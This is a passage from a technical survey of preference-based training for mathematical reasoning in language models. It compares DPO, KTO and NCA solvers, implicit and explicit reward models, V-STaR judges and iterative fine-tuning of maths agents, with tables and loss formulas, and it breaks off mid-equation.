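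The right and wrong solutions often came from different models. For the right ones, Yuan and colleagues sampled 20 attempts, usually from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept a correct one. If none was correct, they moved to stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and as a last resort showed the model the reference solution. For the wrong ones, they used four open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They wanted variety, but this choice also correlates the label with the model that wrote the solution. A policy could therefore lower its loss partly by learning to prefer GPT's style to that of the open models. None of the original solutions came from the Eurus models, so the data were not on-policy.

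### Three ways to train the solver

The 7-billion-parameter solver began as Mistral 7B. SFT on 287,000 correct solutions and some chat data produced Eurus-7B-SFT, from which each preference method started. The preference stage used all 220,000 UltraInteract pairs plus 340,000 pairs of chat responses from UltraFeedback, and only about a fifth of the combined pairs were mathematics. Every method used $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend starting with.

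The third method was noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. NCA trains the policy to tell whether a solution came from the ideal policy or from the reference model, which sets a target for each solution's implicit reward and not just for the gap between two. For one pair the loss is

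$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(y_w)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(y_l)\big).$$

The first term raises the correct solution's reward and the second lowers it. They balance at $\hat r(y_w) = \ln 2$, which with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the correct solution 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference model. The third term always lowers the wrong solution's reward. In the earlier example, where the log-ratios had fallen to −5 and −25, NCA would push the correct solution up about 11 times as hard as it pushed the wrong one down. The same ratio was almost four for KTO, and it is always one for DPO.

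The table shows accuracy in per cent. The five mathematics tests include MATH and GSM-Plus, a set of GSM8K problems altered to test robustness. The multi-turn test lets the model retry after feedback.

| Eurus-7B | MATH | GSM-Plus | Average of five maths tests | Multi-turn maths | Average of all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.6 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
| DPO | 28.3 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 32.4 | 44.5 |
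| KTO | 33.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| NCA | 34.2 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 48.1 |

DPO's 4.3-point loss on MATH is too large for the choice of test problems to explain, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points on 5,000 problems. KTO's 0.6-point gain is well within that noise, and the gap between KTO and NCA is roughly within it too. DPO did the most harm in programming, where accuracy on LeetCode contest problems fell from 20.0% to 8.3%.

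The overall averages make KTO look better than it is, because two multi-turn tests account for more than two thirds of its gain over SFT. The SFT stage had used only single-turn data, so Yuan and colleagues attribute some of the multi-turn improvement to the data. On the other ten tests, KTO gained 0.8 points on average, while DPO lost 3.3.

DPO failed on the 70-billion-parameter model. Its implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity, which means the policy was giving the training solutions almost no probability. KTO and NCA trained normally from the same starting model, a fine-tuned CodeLlama. KTO raised the GSM-Plus score from 58.1% to 62.2% and the MATH score from 40.6% to 41.3%, while NCA raised them to 62.8% and 41.7%. A lower learning rate or a different $\beta$ might have prevented DPO's failure, so this one run is weak evidence against the method.

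Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Mixtral 8x7B on UltraInteract. DPO lowered the model's average over eight reasoning and programming tests from 56.3% to 50.1%, while NCA raised it to 57.9%. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had not been through SFT on UltraInteract, DPO raised the score from 24.5% to 25.5%, and NCA raised it to 35.7%. Two of the Eurus researchers also worked on the NCA paper, so this is not a fully independent replication.

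### The rewards of correct solutions

To explain DPO's poor results, the Eurus team looked at the implicit rewards during training. In the conference version of *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) give the final average reward of the preferred solutions for Eurus-7B as −1.26 under DPO, 0.40 under KTO and 0.16 under NCA. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of −1.26 means a solution is about 300,000 times less likely than under the reference model, which for a 500-token solution is a fall of only about 2.5% per token. The KTO reward corresponds to a solution 55 times more likely, and the NCA reward to one five times more likely. Rewards for the wrong solutions fell under all three methods.

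They explain this by noting that DPO optimises only the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so both rewards can fall. In chat this may do no harm, because a question can have many good answers. A reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so they argue that training should raise the rewards of the correct solutions in the data. They also observe that KTO has both the highest final reward and the highest average accuracy, followed by NCA and then DPO.

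That correlation is weak evidence. Three methods can rank in only six orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. The order of KTO and NCA also depends on which tests are averaged, since NCA is slightly ahead on the five mathematics tests despite its lower reward. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, KTO had the higher final reward (1.07 against 0.33), but NCA had the higher overall average (49.6% against 49.4%). The two methods' reward levels aren't strictly comparable, because NCA pushes the correct solution's reward back down once it passes $\ln 2$ and KTO does not. The reward averages also presumably include the preferred chat responses, which made up most of the data.

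The remaining evidence is a single contrast between DPO and the other two methods, and DPO's loss differs from theirs in more than its effect on correct solutions. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports that making better responses more likely did not consistently raise a model's win probability, and that the best results came before the gap between better and worse responses reached its maximum. The Llama-2-70B experiment supports the Eurus explanation more strongly because the researchers kept the pairs fixed and changed only the loss. Even there, the probabilities of correct solutions did not track accuracy on every task.

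### How far the data explain DPO's losses

Yuan and colleagues also varied the training data in the Llama-3-8B experiments. They made a second version of UltraInteract by replacing all the GPT solutions with ones from open models. More than half of these solutions came from Llama models, and some came from Eurus models. In another experiment, they broke the original trees into single-turn pairs. The table shows the average over the same 12 tests.

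| Data for Llama-3-8B | SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraInteract | 46.6 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Original, single-turn pairs | 46.6 | 47.1 | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| Open-model version | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Both versions together | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 |

DPO's 4.2-point loss appears only in the first row. Much of it came from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of easy word problems, where accuracy dropped by 28 and 16 points. Accuracy on university-level questions held steady, so DPO may have disrupted how the model presented or carried out simple solutions more than its understanding of mathematics. KTO beats DPO in every row, but its lead shrinks from 7 points to between 1 and 2.3.

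The MATH results are more mixed. With single-turn pairs, all three methods scored below SFT's 32.0%, and DPO scored lowest at 27.1%. With the open-model solutions, DPO scored 37.5%, almost level with SFT at 37.7% and above NCA at 36.2%. This fits the suspicion that DPO was hurt by pairs whose two responses came from different kinds of model. But the open-model version also had shorter solutions and no logic problems, which may explain part of the difference.

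Another experiment weakens the case that KTO learned from the correctness labels. Llama-3-8B averaged 54.0% on the five mathematics tests after SFT and 56.1% after KTO on the mixture. KTO on UltraInteract alone gave 55.9%. KTO on the chat pairs alone gave 56.3%, about the same gain without any UltraInteract pairs.

DPO can lower a model's accuracy even when it trains on the model's own solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the same model on them. Its MATH-500 accuracy went from 45.2% to 46.6% with KTO, 35.6% with NCA and 25.8% with DPO. They were training the model to judge solutions rather than produce them, and the DPO version was the best judge of the three despite being the worst solver. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, gained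 6 points with DPO from the same starting model and its own solutions. The gap between the two DPO results suggests that the training settings matter at least as much as the choice between DPO and KTO.

### A reward model from the same pairs

The reward model, EurusRM-7B, starts as a copy of Eurus-7B-SFT with a new output layer that gives a single score. It trained on the pairs that the solvers had used, 240,000 further pairs made by matching right and wrong attempts from different turns, and about 3,000 safety examples. For the chat and safety data, Yuan and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For UltraInteract they added an absolute term:

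$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the model's scores for the right and the wrong solution. The first term depends only on $r_w - r_l$, while the other two push $r_w$ above zero and $r_l$ below it. Those two terms are the cross-entropy loss on individually labeled solutions, so the sum combines the two standard ways to train an outcome reward model.

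The absolute term raised accuracy from 77.5% to 87.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. It made little difference in best-of-16, where GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.3% and MATH accuracy from 16.9% to 17.3%. When Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on chat data alone, adding the term made the model worse.

The Eurus study used solutions from Mistral-7B-Instruct for best-of-N. The comparison includes Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model trained for helpful and harmless chat.

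| Selection among Mistral's solutions | GSM8K, N = 4 | GSM8K, N = 16 | MATH, N = 4 | MATH, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.1 | 40.2 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| Majority voting | 49.5 | 52.8 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 52.8 | 56.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| EurusRM-7B | 53.7 | 57.3 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Pass@N | 64.1 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 35.5 |

On GSM8K, EurusRM-7B stayed more than 4 points ahead of majority voting. On MATH, its lead shrank from 2.4 points at four samples to 0.5 at sixteen, which is within the noise. Both methods missed many of the problems counted by pass@16, which are those with at least one right solution among the 16. EurusRM-7B picked a right solution for 71% of these problems on GSM8K and 49% on MATH.

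Starling-RM-34B nearly matched EurusRM-7B on GSM8K but did worse than random choice on MATH. It scored 90.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 87.0% for EurusRM-7B, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have chosen the wrong reward model.

A random choice should be equally accurate at any N, but the random baseline on MATH fell from 11.5% with two samples to 8.5% with sixteen. The later samples were probably worse than the first ones, in which case the table understates the benefit of a larger N.

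EurusRM-7B also improved the results of stronger models, including one ten times its size. In tests by Yuan, Li and colleagues on MATH-500, using it to choose among 64 solutions raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 44.6% to 51.8%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 63.2% to 72.2%.

### The missing experiment

The KTO and reward model results on MATH aren't directly comparable because the solvers were different. The KTO model scored 33.2% with one solution per problem, but Eurus-7B already scored 32.6% before KTO. The reward model scored 17.3% by choosing among sixteen solutions from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored about 12% on its own. The initial difference between the solvers, about 20 points, is larger than the 16-point gap between the two results.

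Comparing the gains instead would favour the reward model, with about 5 points against 0.6 for KTO, but would be just as misleading. The Eurus solver had already learned from the correct solutions in UltraInteract during SFT, which left less for KTO to add. Mistral-7B-Instruct had no such training, so its samples may have contained more mistakes that a reward model trained on UltraInteract could detect. Yuan and colleagues also tested the trained solvers with both written reasoning and Python programs, and reported whichever did better.

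A fair comparison would use Eurus-7B-SFT as the base solver, since the DPO, KTO and NCA models and the reward model were all trained from it. It would first compare one solution from each preference-trained model with the reward model's choice among 16 solutions from Eurus-7B-SFT, on the same problems and in the same format. Majority voting over those 16 would show how much of the gain depended on the reward model. Running the reward model on 16 solutions from the KTO model as well would show whether the gains from training and selection add up or whether both correct the same mistakes. On the full MATH test set, each solver would have to write 80,000 solutions, which takes little computing compared with the training runs. To attribute any difference to the method, the researchers would also have to train the reward model and the solvers on identical pairs, without the 240,000 extra ones,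 and repeat the training with several random seeds.

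## Using DPO and KTO to train the judge: V-STaR and implicit reward models

The Eurus study trained its solvers with DPO and KTO, and gave its reward model a new output layer to produce a score. But any model trained with DPO or KTO already provides a score, its implicit reward, which best-of-N can use to rank candidates. DPO's main weakness in training solvers is that it can make right solutions less likely along with wrong ones. This may do little harm in a judge as long as the gap between them grows, because a judge only has to score right solutions above wrong ones.

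### V-STaR

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a solver and a judge from the same samples. Earlier self-training methods fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions and discarded the rest. V-STaR also uses the wrong solutions in training the judge.

The solver began as Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. After SFT on GSM8K's human-written solutions, it generated 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program checked the final answers. The team added the correct solutions to the solver's training set and all 16 to the judge's. They then fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on the solver's enlarged set to get the next solver. Three rounds produced 48 solutions per problem.

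In one training example, Andy walks 50 metres to school, walks home again and then walks to the market, covering 140 metres in all. The problem is to find the distance from his house to the market. One sampled solution correctly subtracts both school trips and gets 40 metres, while another leaves out the walk home and gets 90. The judge was trained with DPO on preference pairs like this one. The model fine-tuned only on human-written solutions served as both its starting point and the reference model.

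On a new problem, the final solver writes many solutions and the judge picks the one it gives the highest probability. Hosseini and colleagues rank solutions by this probability alone, without dividing it by the reference model's.

Choosing among 64 solutions, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics than earlier self-training and verification methods. With 7 billion parameters, it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, although the larger model had only eight worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Part of the lead over self-training comes from the extra sampling, because the self-training methods generated only one solution per problem. One of the mathematics tests used only 150 problems from the easiest level of MATH, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points.

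A fairer baseline trained both models on 48 solutions per problem, all from the first solver. V-STaR beat this too, so collecting the same number of solutions in rounds from an improving solver worked better. V-STaR was also more accurate than majority voting, though its lead narrowed slightly beyond 64 candidates. In one problem, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, and the flock has already had one meal of 15 cups and another of 25. Majority voting gave 2 cups for the last meal, while the judge picked a solution with the correct answer, 20.

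Using the judge to choose the solver's training data helped less. In a programming experiment, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem in each round and kept the eight correct ones that the judge scored highest. After three rounds they saw no substantial gain.

### Estimating best-of-k from one pool

Earlier teams measured best-of-k by drawing k solutions, letting the judge pick one, and repeating this several times to average out the luck of the draw. Hosseini and colleagues replace the repetition with a formula. The solver writes a fixed pool of $N$ solutions, and the judge ranks them. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the solution ranked $j$-th is right and 0 if it is wrong. This solution ranks highest in $\binom{N-j}{k-1}$ groups of $k$, because the other $k-1$ members must come from the $N-j$ solutions below it. Adding up the groups that right solutions win, and dividing by the number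 of all groups, gives

$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j \binom{N-j}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Suppose the judge ranks four candidates right, wrong, right, wrong, and $k = 2$. Of the six possible pairs, the top candidate wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one. The right solutions therefore win 3 + 1 = 4 of the 6 pairs, so best-of-2 accuracy is 67%, compared with 50% for a random choice. Pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, because only one pair contains two wrong solutions.

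The main V-STaR results use $N = 128$ and $k = 64$. The top-ranked solution belongs to half of all possible groups of 64, so whether it is correct determines half of a problem's estimate. The formula removes the noise from drawing groups, but a different pool of 128 solutions could still give a different result.

### DPO against other ways to train a verifier

Hosseini and colleagues also trained an ordinary ORM-style verifier on the same data. On GSM8K, its accuracy stopped improving beyond about four candidates, while accuracy with the DPO judge kept rising until about 16 and then levelled off. On programming problems, the ORM did worse than the DPO judge with more than 16 candidates.

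This comparison probably understates what an ORM can do. To save compute, the team trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a model's original weights and train small additional matrices. That may handicap an ORM more than DPO, because an ORM has to learn a new kind of output, while DPO adjusts token probabilities the model already produces. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021, on 100 solutions per problem, kept raising GSM8K accuracy as the number of candidates grew to about 400. The V-STaR result is therefore evidence for using DPO to train Llama 2 judges with adapters, but only weak evidence about fully trained ORMs.

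Two of the V-STaR researchers later worked on *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model to answer whether a solution is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The strongest version writes out a check of the solution first and averages the score over 32 such checks. It outperformed both standard and DPO verifiers in best-of-N. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 judge chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, GSM8K accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%.

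In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount when bundled. A wrong solution charged $8 for both. The standard verifier gave it 0.999, and the verifier that wrote out its checks gave it 0.0015.

### A better judge can be a worse solver

V-STaR's DPO judge got better at ranking solutions but worse at producing them. Its best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose sharply within 2,000 training updates, but its pass@1 started to fall after a small number of updates. In Yuan and colleagues' Free Process Rewards experiment, DPO also produced a good judge but a poor solver. Training a judge with cross-entropy lowered its MATH-500 accuracy as a solver from 45.2% to 28.6%. The KTO version was the only one that improved as a solver, and it was the worst judge.

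A model can learn to rank solutions correctly without becoming good at producing them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward can place every right solution above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of right solutions grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is 2.7. A model that solves a problem once in a million tries could therefore learn to rank its solutions perfectly and still succeed fewer than three times in a million.

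They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the implicit reward picked the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it could not generate any valid routes itself.

### Step scores from whole-solution labels

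An implicit reward can also score individual steps. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and a developer can split that sum at any point. Yuan and colleagues define the value of the first $t$ steps as

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)},$$

and the score of step $t$ as $q_t - q_{t-1}$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio for that step's tokens.

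Suppose two solutions to the cookie problem both open with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", and the judge makes this step twice as likely as the reference model does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the step scores 0.035. The correct solution continues with "8 × 12 = 96", which scores 0.055 if the judge makes it three times as likely. The wrong one continues with "8 / 16 = 0.5", which scores −0.115 if the judge makes it only a tenth as likely. Yuan and colleagues judge each solution by its lowest step score, so the wrong solution ranks lower because of its mistaken step.

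They also prove that the value of a partial solution is a kind of average over all the ways in which the reference model could finish it:

$$q_t = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the probability ratio for the finished solution. It is the product of the ratio for the first $t$ steps, which is fixed, and the ratio for the remaining steps. Multiplying the second ratio by the reference model's probabilities gives the judge's probabilities for the possible endings, which sum to one. The expectation therefore equals the first ratio, whose scaled logarithm is $q_t$.

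The exponential weights the average heavily towards the endings with the highest reward, so this value is not the chance of finishing correctly. If half of the endings had a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0, the value with $\beta = 0.05$ would be 0.965, not 0.5. The formula also holds for any two language models, however they were trained, so it can't guarantee that high-scoring steps are sound. That depends on how well the implicit reward tracks correctness, including on endings that never appeared in the training data.

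### Four losses compared as judges

Yuan and colleagues made each judge they compared by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own solutions. DPO and NCA used pairs of solutions, while KTO and cross-entropy used individual solutions. The cross-entropy version used the usual ORM loss, with $\sigma(\hat r(y))$ as the predicted probability that solution $y$ is correct.

Each judge then selected solutions to MATH-500 problems from three generators. The table shows percentage accuracy with 64 candidates, and the average over all three generators with 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Math-Shepherd, the main baseline, is a process reward model trained on automatic step labels.

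| Judge | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without further training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |

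The second row ranks solutions by the probabilities of the original Llama model, which alone gives much of the benefit. On average, KTO training added nothing to this, while DPO training added 4.6 points, mostly by improving the choice among Mistral's solutions. For the 70-billion-parameter generator, DPO raised accuracy by only 1.2 points over the untrained judge. With 500 test problems, the 1-point difference between DPO and NCA is too small to rank them.

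KTO may have done poorly because of the shape of its loss. Its updates shrink once a solution's log-ratio has moved far from the reference point, which limits the gap it can create between right and wrong solutions. These smaller updates may also have helped preserve the model's ability to solve problems.

The reference model added little at test time. A DPO judge that used no reference model in training or scoring averaged 50.3%. This result supports ranking solutions by probability alone, as V-STaR does, at least when the starting model is already good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

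The KTO and cross-entropy judges did worse than plain majority voting when each picked its top-scoring solution. Yuan and colleagues then added up each judge's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. With this method, both judges beat majority voting, and cross-entropy became the best of the four judges.

Cross-entropy also needed less data than DPO. It improved all three generators even with one training solution per problem. DPO did poorly with two per problem, partly because many problems then had no right-wrong pair. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, two samples form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half. For both losses, the number of solutions per problem mattered more than the number of problems.

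Yuan and colleagues tried several other changes to the DPO judge's training data, and none gave a consistent gain. They added chat or programming examples, replaced half of the solutions with ones from a different Llama model, and trained further on step labels. Removing near-duplicate solutions lowered the average to 47.6%.

The study does not include an ordinary ORM trained on the same solutions. Its ready-made ORMs averaged about 47%, but they were trained on other data. The study therefore shows that implicit rewards can work well in best-of-N, but not that they work better than rewards from a separate output layer.

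### Do implicit rewards generalise worse?

An explicit reward model computes its score with a separate output layer, as an ordinary ORM does. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward on three chat datasets, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on new examples from the training dataset and over 90% on other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case.

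The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to choose preference pairs for two further rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. They did not test reasoning.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. On its reasoning prompts, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 54.1, while several explicit reward models of similar size scored 61 to 66. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit reward.

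Razin and colleagues did isolate it by training both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. RewardMATH is a dataset of right and wrong mathematics solutions, and UltraFeedback is the chat dataset from the earlier KTO experiments. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the better response, in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
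|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and programming | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row matters most for reasoning. Both reward models had learned to judge mathematics almost perfectly, but on solutions from another source the implicit one did little better than chance. But in the third row, the implicit reward model was 10 points ahead on mathematics and programming after training on chat, so implicit rewards aren't worse under every change of data. Razin and colleagues conclude that they are especially sensitive to changes in wording.

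They explain this by analyzing a single training update. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, so raising one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar representations, even if they use different words. An implicit reward, however, can rise only if specific tokens become more likely, which makes the alternatives less likely.

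A small case shows the effect. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue a solution with "so" or "thus", and the preferred solution in the training data has "so". In their analysis, which holds the internal representations fixed, the effect on another solution's reward at a matching point is proportional to

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p - p' + \sum_v \pi(v)\,\pi'(v).$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the next-token distributions at the two points, $p$ is the probability of the other solution's token at the training point, and $p'$ is the probability of the training token at the other point. In this example, each of the last three terms has magnitude 0.5. A solution with "so" gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and an equally good one with "thus" gets −0.5, which means that rewarding one wording penalises the other.

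Razin and colleagues found the same thing in a deliberately simple experiment. They trained reward models to prefer four sentences agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it, then tested the models on paraphrases. Explicit reward models got every paraphrase right. Implicit ones got about 2% right, far below chance, so training had taught them the wrong preference for the new wording.

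A competing explanation for why implicit rewards do worse was that the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian cycle result counts against this. Further tests ruled out the reference model and the use of intermediate tokens as causes.

V-STaR largely avoids this weakness because its judge ranks solutions from the same family of solvers that supplied its training data. The Free Process Rewards judges were trained on Llama's solutions, so ranking Mistral's was a somewhat harder test, but the DPO version still tripled Mistral's accuracy.

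### A reply from 2026

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, agree that implicit rewards are often unreliable, but they blame the training rather than the log-ratio. Outcome labels constrain only the total for a finished solution, but developers use the scores of individual steps. Suppose a wrong three-step solution should have a total of −2. Scores of 0, −2 and 0 would locate a mistake in the second step, but −2, 0 and 0 fit the label equally well.

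Their remedy trains the score at every point in the solution. With $T$ tokens, an outcome label $c$ and a margin $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-c)\log(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m))\big], \qquad \bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Dividing by $t$ stops scores from growing with length. The token-level verifier of 2021 also predicted the final outcome after every token, but here the prediction comes from the log-ratio.

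Gao and colleagues compared this prefix-trained judge with other reward models on best-of-N selection and ProcessBench. In best-of-N, the candidates came from the same solver as the training solutions. In ProcessBench, the judge must find the first wrong step in solutions written in a different format. The F1 score for ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The best-of-N columns show average accuracy over MATH-500 and a second mathematics test.

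| Judge | Best-of-N, Qwen3 0.6B | Best-of-N, Qwen3 8B | ProcessBench, Qwen3 0.6B | ProcessBench, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (Q-RM) | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| Implicit, DPO | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Implicit, prefix-trained | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

When the candidates resembled the training data, the DPO judge was within a point of the explicit one. On the unfamiliar format, it was 10 points behind with the smaller model and 3 points behind with the larger one. Prefix training closed both gaps while still using the log-ratio, which supports the argument that the original training caused them.

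But it answers only part of the objection. The paraphrase and RewardMATH failures involved scores for complete responses, so difficulty dividing a total among steps can't explain them. Gao and colleagues did not repeat those tests with their new judge.

Results also depend on how developers read the scores. Gao and colleagues got higher ProcessBench scores from every implicit judge by using the current step's log-ratio instead of the running total. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) likewise picks the scoring method and threshold separately for each model it tests on ProcessBench. The best token weighting in training also depends on the task. Giving later tokens more weight improved best-of-N, while giving earlier tokens more weight helped locate mistakes.

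The judge that scored steps better also produced a better solver when used in training. Gao and colleagues used the judges as an additional reward in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when the reward depended only on the final answer, 34.3% with the DPO judge and 36.3% with the prefix-trained judge.

Explicit models can also learn step scores from outcome labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labelled every step of a solution right or wrong according to its final answer. Because many of those labels are false, the model can also assign probability to a third, undecided option, which reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a label. FreePRM reached an F1 score of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.3 for EurusPRM, a released scorer that uses the log-ratio, but the two had different starting models and training data.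 A more closely matched baseline, which used the same Qwen2.5-Math family and Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels, scored 28.9.

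## Fine-tuning on fresh and selected solutions: maths agents, Qwen2.5-Math and later recipes

Best-of-N leaves the solver unchanged, so it needs N solutions and a judge for every new problem. Fine-tuning the solver on the selected solutions moves the sampling and judging into training. V-STaR's solver was fine-tuned this way, on its own correct solutions. Later teams extended the idea to DPO, KTO and reinforcement learning, often using fresh solutions from the current model.

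### Three ways to train on a selection

In each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates N solutions to each training problem, a checker or reward model accepts some of them, and SFT makes the accepted ones more likely. The new policy then generates the next batch. With a perfect checker and perfect imitation, the new policy would generate only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as before. In practice, easy problems dominate the data unless developers cap the number of solutions per problem. A problem the model solves 90% of the time yields 18 times as many accepted solutions as one it solves 5% of the time.

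Best-of-N distillation trains the policy so that one sample is as good as the best of N. The loop is the same, but SFT uses only the highest-scoring solution from each group of N. Repeating it compounds quickly. If $u$ is a solution's rank in the original policy's output, the best of N has a rank below $t$ with probability $t^N$. A policy that has learned this distribution perfectly then supplies the samples for the second round, so the probability becomes

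$$(t^N)^N = t^{N^2}.$$

After $k$ rounds, one sample is as good as the best of $N^k$. With a perfect checker, $N = 4$ and a 40% success rate, one round would raise accuracy to 87% and two rounds to 99.97%. But the reward model's mistakes compound in the same way. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy fell when the verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions, and two perfect rounds with $N = 20$ would be equivalent to choosing among 400.

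The third loop builds DPO pairs from the N solutions, with the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy generates the next batch. If solutions are scored only as right or wrong, developers draw one of each at random. A reward model can also rank eight correct solutions to form a pair, though the two may then differ mostly in style.

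### Maths agents that write code

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, training on new solutions in each round. Their agents are language models that can write Python code, read its output and continue, for up to six turns.

The maths-agent researchers first fine-tuned four models on up to 510,000 worked solutions by a larger model. They then split 60,000 training problems into three sets, one for each round of preference training. In each round, the current model generated 20 solutions per problem, and the previous round's model generated another 10. A program checked the final answers. The models sometimes gave a memorised correct answer despite an error message from their own code, so the researchers removed these cases from the correct solutions. They trained on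 one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round.

An agent's solution mixes its own text with the interpreter's output. Let $a_h$ be what the model writes in turn $h$, and $s_h$ everything before it. The interpreter's output has the same probability whichever model wrote the code, so it cancels from the log-ratio of policy to reference. The implicit reward is then

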